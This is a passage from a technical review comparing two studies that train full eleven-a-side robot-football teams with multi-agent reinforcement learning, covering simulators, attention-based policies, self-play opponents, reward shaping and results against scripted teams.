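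The weaknesses could also be used for training, which Samvelyan and colleagues name as future work. An earlier chapter of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest starting conditions separately can miss the hardest combination. In its example of three opponents and four environments, pairing the opponent and environment that are hardest on average gives a regret of 0.4, but another pair has a regret of 0.6. The chapter's method, MAESTRO, searches over pairs and produced more robust agents in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. Both games have one player a side, so these results do not cover teams.

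## Eleven against eleven in two robot-football simulators

The eleven-a-side results discussed so far all come from Google Research Football, where each player observes the whole pitch. Two studies trained complete teams in robot football, where players see only part of it. Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 versus 11 simulated robotic football*, wrote a simplified two-dimensional simulator and trained a team on one desktop computer to beat several hand-written opponents. Qin and colleagues used the official RoboCup simulator, which also runs Keepaway and Half Field Offense, and their best teams lost by almost 13 goals per match. The different simulators may explain the gap in results, but the studies also differ in their opponents, rewards and amount of training.

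### A simulator built for speed

RoboCup's simulator runs each player as a separate program with its own network connection, and it models stamina, fouls and throw-ins. In the dissertation *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to eleven aside simulated robot soccer*, Smit (2022) removed all of that simulator's waiting times, but it ran only about 61 steps per second with 22 players. Smit's new simulator runs 1,533 steps per second. It is faster because it is compiled to machine code and has simpler rules. Players cannot collide, tire or commit fouls, and the ball bounces off the sidelines.

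The new simulator keeps the restricted view of robot football. A player sees only the 180 degrees in front of it. It receives the positions and speeds of the ball and players in that area, along with its own position, its starting position and the time left. It then chooses two numbers, one for moving forwards or backwards and one for turning.

Ten copies of the game running on a 12-core processor played 100 matches of 400 steps each in about 58 seconds, while one graphics card trained the networks. At that rate, each of the study's 55-hour training runs contains about 137 million steps.

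### Attention, shared networks and a slow-moving opponent

Smit and colleagues started from MAPPO and halved the usual limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy. They made larger changes to the networks and the opponents.

The number of players in view can change when a player turns, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed length. Smit and colleagues' policy handles this with attention. One small network turns each visible teammate into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each opponent. The policy then scores each visible player's current relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the lists using those weights. If three players have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 79% and the others about 11% each.

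The result doesn't depend on the order in which the players are listed, so the network doesn't have to learn to interpret an opponent separately for each position in the list. The computation grows in proportion to the number of players, whereas an earlier design compared every pair, which means 231 pairs for 22 players. The critic uses the same mechanism but receives the full state of the game. The policy also has an LSTM, so it can remember players who have moved out of view.

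All eleven players share one policy and one critic, and each player's starting position indicates its role to the policy. Calculating a whole team's actions in one batch cut the time needed to play matches by 64%.

**The first goals.** Early in training, each player i receives an extra reward:

rᵢ = gᵢ + 0.1 bᵢ + 0.05 aᵢ

Here g is +1 or −1 for a goal, b is the speed of the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a is the player's own speed towards the ball. The last term differs between teammates, so a player is rewarded for its own movement even if nobody scores. During this phase the opponents act at random. Once the team scores in more than 75% of its matches, only the reward for goals remains. Smit reports that this phase takes less than 2% of the training time.

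**The opponent.** After that, the team plays against a slowly changing copy of itself. After every update, the opponent's weights θ₂ move 1% of the way towards the learner's weights θ₁:

θ₂ ← 0.01 θ₁ + 0.99 θ₂

If the learner stopped changing, the opponent would need 69 updates to close half the gap between them. Because the opponent changes this slowly, a bad update worsens the learner's results, whereas in plain self-play both teams would get worse together. The opponent also stops changing whenever the learner's average result falls below 0.55, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

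Averaging weights is a rough substitute for playing against many past versions, because it still produces one opponent with one style. Smit and colleagues also tried league training, in which the team played against saved versions and faced each one more often the more it lost to it. League training was slightly slower and varied more between runs. They suspect it would do better against stronger opponents, but did not test this.

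### What the team could beat

The researchers wrote three test opponents. The first acts at random. In the second, the "naive" team, every player runs to the ball and kicks it towards the goal. The third, the "teamwork" team, adds defenders who form a semicircle around their own goal. A fourth opponent was trained with the same learning method for 55 hours with two players a side. Its attention networks accept any number of players, so it could play eleven-a-side without changes.

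The table shows average results over 500 eleven-a-side matches, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw:

| Opponent | Team trained at eleven-a-side | Team trained at two-a-side |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Teamwork | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Trained at two-a-side | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Trained at eleven-a-side | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The eleven-a-side team did best against every opponent, and 500 matches are enough to rule out match-to-match luck as the reason. But Smit used the best of several training runs for each learned team, so the table doesn't show what a typical run achieves. On average over three runs, the eleven-a-side team overtook the naive opponent after 18 hours, the teamwork opponent after 31 and the two-a-side team after 45.

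Players trained at two-a-side learned the wrong positioning for eleven-a-side. They all chased the ball, which makes more sense with only one teammate, and stood 8.6 metres from each other on average, compared with 26.9 metres for players trained at eleven-a-side.

The level of play is hard to judge because the strongest hand-written opponent follows two simple rules. Smit and colleagues acknowledge that top RoboCup teams position themselves and pass much better.

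The researchers retrained the system with each of two parts removed in turn and measured each version against the naive team. Without the slow-moving opponent, the team still improved, but much more slowly. With ordinary networks in place of attention, it never improved. These tests are more informative than anything available for TiZero's parts in full matches, but the first removes both the averaging and the freezing, and the second changes both the policy and the critic, so neither isolates a single change. The comparison uses the median of three runs for the full system and doesn't report how much the reduced versions vary. Nobody tested separate networks for each player, so the evidence for parameter sharing concerns speed, not the quality of play.

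Smit also tried to improve credit assignment by giving the critic every player's action, so that it could, in principle, reward a good pass even when the rest of the team played badly. Three such methods, including MADDPG, beat the naive team at some point and then collapsed, one after about 100 hours. Smit suspects that the critic's task became too difficult once it also had to model the players' actions.

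With neural networks choosing the actions, the official RoboCup simulator ran about 14 times slower than the simplified one. Smit trained the same method there for seven days, or about 30 million steps at that speed. Results against a naive team improved but stayed below 0.1. Players needed more precise actions in this simulator, and the team scored few goals until its actions became less random. In the simplified simulator, the team took 18 hours, or about 45 million steps, to draw level with the naive opponent. The RoboCup run therefore had fewer steps and a harder task, and its result doesn't show which mattered more.

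### R2D-RL: the official simulator as a learning environment

In a RoboCup competition, the simulator advances every 100 milliseconds whether or not a player's command has arrived. A learner trained this way would sometimes credit a result to an action that never happened. Qin and colleagues' R2D-RL makes the simulator wait until every player has acted. The players make learned decisions only in open play, and existing code handles kick-offs, free kicks and corners.

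The opponent is HELIOS-base, a complete scripted team that passes, intercepts and keeps a formation. Its open-source code is related to the HELIOS teams that have won the RoboCup league several times.

Each player receives 97 numbers: 6 about itself, 4 about the ball, 4 for each of 11 opponents and 10 teammates, and 3 about the match. These come from the player's own estimate of the pitch, based on what it has seen, while MAPPO's critic receives 136 numbers describing the full state. The experiments switch off wind, visual noise and random errors in movement and kicking, so the official simulator is also easier here than in competition.

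If a player's position is unknown, its four numbers in the input are zeros, with no flag to distinguish missing information from a real position. The players are also listed in whatever order the underlying code tracks them, so the same place in the list can refer to different players at different times. Attention over players, as in Smit and colleagues' system, would remove the ordering problem. Their version without attention never improved, so the ordering is a plausible reason for poor learning in R2D-RL too, although no experiment has tested this.

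The policy controls a player through one of two action interfaces. With the Base interface, it chooses from 16 football actions, such as a through pass, an interception, a shot or a short move in one of four directions. HELIOS code then turns the choice into a physical command. For a pass, the policy chooses only the type, and the code chooses the receiver. With the Hybrid interface, the policy chooses the physical command itself (turn, dash, kick or catch) and its power or angle. This gives it more freedom, but it has to learn even how to kick straight.

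Like TiZero, R2D-RL masks actions that make no sense at that moment, but its Base mask also makes shooting the only available action whenever HELIOS's own test finds that a shot is possible. The learner then does not decide when to shoot, so results with the mask partly reflect the judgement of the people who wrote HELIOS. TiKick's "built-in" action raised a similar objection.

**The possession-value reward.** Besides +1 and −1 for goals, the team earns a reward for moving the ball to more valuable places. Qin and colleagues take the values from a published grid of 1,600 cells based on professional matches, with a maximum of 0.5714 near the goal. The reward is

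α × max(0, V(ball) − M)

where V(ball) is the value of the ball's current cell and M is the highest value the team has reached so far in the episode. It applies only while a teammate is close enough to kick the ball. The factor α is 2 in drills and 1 in matches. Suppose a match starts with the ball at a value of 0.05. Carrying it to a cell worth 0.12 earns 0.07, and losing it there costs nothing. A second attack that reaches the same cell earns nothing, and a third that reaches 0.20 earns 0.08. A goal pays out whatever is left, up to the maximum.

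The grid describes human football, so the researchers checked it in 510 matches between two HELIOS-base teams. Possessions that passed through the least valuable tenth of the grid led to a goal 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the most valuable tenth. The reward does point players in a useful direction, but as with the checkpoint reward, a team can't earn any more of it after its first goal of a match.

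### Drills: the same method, opposite results

Qin and colleagues set up five attacking drills. The first has no opponent, and the other four have HELIOS-base defenders. Training lasted 3 million steps for the two drills with one attacker and 5 million for the three with several. The table gives the percentage of attacks that ended in a goal with both the possession-value reward and the mask in use. The last column shows QMIX's three runs separately.

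| Drill | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | QMIX, each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty goal | 100 | 94 | 95 | |
| One attacker, one opponent | 77 | 66 | 61 | 96, 86, 0 |
| Support from a teammate | 71 | 71 | 29 | 86, 0, 0 |
| Finding a passing lane | 51 | 55 | 50 | 66, 84, 0 |
| Compact defence | 31 | 32 | 49 | 42, 48, 56 |

QMIX's averages combine runs that learned to score often with runs that never scored at all, though these runs differed only in their random seed. Qin and colleagues suggest that QMIX depends on finding useful attacks early, which fits the earlier evidence that value-based methods suffer when their stored experience contains few successes. A single QMIX run is weak evidence of how well the method performs, since the same drill can produce a result of 86% or 0%.

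QMIX did best on the compact defence, the hardest drill for the PPO methods. With three runs each, this is weak evidence of an advantage, but it shows that monotonic mixing did not prevent a team from learning to attack together.

The extra reward and the mask mattered more as the drills got harder. With neither, no method scored in more than about 1% of attacks in any drill with several attackers. Against the compact defence, MAPPO and IPPO needed both. The mask sometimes reduced scoring in easier drills. With the extra reward, IPPO scored in 89% of its attacks against one opponent without the mask and 66% with it.

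The Hybrid interface was harder still. Qin and colleagues tested it with ParaDQN, a value-based method for actions that take a power or an angle. ParaDQN always scored into an empty goal but almost never scored in the drills with several attackers.

### Full matches after 30 million steps

One policy controlled all eleven players, including the goalkeeper, against HELIOS-base. Each method had three training runs of 30 million steps, or 10,000 matches, with the extra reward and the masks. Each finished policy then played 50 matches.

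| Team | Goal difference per match | Goals scored in 150 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random play, Base actions | −19.47 | |
| MAPPO | −12.83 | 2 |
| IPPO | −12.71 | 3 |
| QMIX | −22.78 | 0 |
| Random play, Hybrid actions | −31.18 | |
| ParaDQN, Hybrid actions | −26.22 | 0 |
| HELIOS-base, scripted | 0.04 | |

The scripted team's figure comes from a separate set of matches and is only a rough reference. The learned teams hardly ever scored, so the goal differences mostly measure how many goals they conceded. MAPPO and IPPO conceded about seven fewer per match than random players, so they had learned something. QMIX did worse than random play, but the gap of 3.3 goals is about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. Song and colleagues also found that QMIX won no full matches in Google Research Football after more than three times as many steps.

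Qin and colleagues first point to credit assignment, because the shared reward gives a distant full-back no specific feedback on where to stand. A team that never scores receives only penalties from the scoring reward, and the possession-value reward is given for moving the ball, not for finding space. In the test matches, that reward made up only 0.19% of the total size of MAPPO's rewards and 0.27% of IPPO's, and almost all the rest was the −1 for conceding.

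The researchers also watched the players and saw that ParaDQN's often stood still or turned on the spot. MAPPO's and IPPO's players, when away from the ball, gave similar probabilities to several directions of movement. In training, players draw their actions at random from these probabilities, but in testing they always take the most likely one. Suppose a player moves up with probability 26%, down with 24%, and left or right with 25% each. Over 100 steps of training, it moves up only two more times than down on average. Over 100 steps of a test match, if the probabilities stay the same, it moves up every time and abandons its position.

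Part of the collapse may therefore come from how the researchers tested the policies. Rerunning the test matches with actions sampled from the same policies would measure this effect without further training.

Qin and colleagues describe these explanations as hypotheses, since they have not isolated the causes, and warn that three runs per method give limited statistical power. They did not test separate rewards for each player or isolate the effect of giving the possession-value reward only once per match.

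Shared rewards also do not fully explain the R2D-RL results, since Song and colleagues' teams shared rewards too and still won about half of their eleven-a-side matches. The lack of a goalkeeper may explain some of the conceded goals. Song and colleagues left the keeper to the built-in AI, while the R2D-RL policies had to learn goalkeeping and, as Qin and colleagues note, showed no clear sign of it.

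### How much of the failure is the budget?

With 12 matches running in parallel, MAPPO trained at about 155 joint steps per second, where a joint step is one decision by the whole team. At that speed, 30 million steps take 54 hours, though the actual runs probably took longer because they used only two parallel matches. At the same speed, the 100 million steps in Song and colleagues' comparison would take seven and a half days per run, and Smit and colleagues' 137 million would take ten. TiZero's training took 45 days on 800 CPUs, according to Lin and colleagues.

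A faster simulator would speed up training less than one might expect from these numbers. With random players, which need no networks or training, the same 12 matches produced 427 steps per second. If playing and training alternate, the simulator takes up a little over a third of MAPPO's time, so even an infinitely fast one would make training only about 1.6 times as fast.

Thirty million steps is little training for this problem. In Google Research Football, PPO still lost to the medium opponent after 50 million steps, even though it controlled one player at a time. Goals are also rarer in R2D-RL. When HELIOS-base played itself, each side scored about 0.46 goals per match, so even a competent team would score only about once every 6,600 steps. The trained MAPPO team scored two goals in 150 matches. At that rate it would score about 130 goals in 10,000 matches, and at the rate it conceded,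 it would let in about 128,000.

More steps would add more of the same experience, and most of it would be defeat. The two studies gave their teams very different starting points:

| | Smit and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Simplified | Official RoboCup |
| Length of a training match | 400 steps | 3,000 steps |
| Opponents in training | Random players, then a slow copy of the team | HELIOS-base from the first match |
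| Extra reward | Until the team scores regularly | Until the first goal of each match |
| Training steps | About 137 million | 30 million |

Smit and colleagues' team could score early because its first opponents were no better than it was. Qin and colleagues used no curriculum and no self-play, and did not start their policies from ones trained in the drills. They also kept the full penalty for conceding, against an opponent that scored more than a dozen times per match. Song and colleagues had to reduce that penalty to rescue a failing IPPO run with the same discount factor.

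R2D-RL can start play from any arrangement of the ball and players, so a curriculum like TiZero's is possible. It does not yet support learned opponents, which self-play would need. Qin and colleagues plan to add them, and caution that with longer training, performance could level off or the team could learn only how to play against HELIOS-base.
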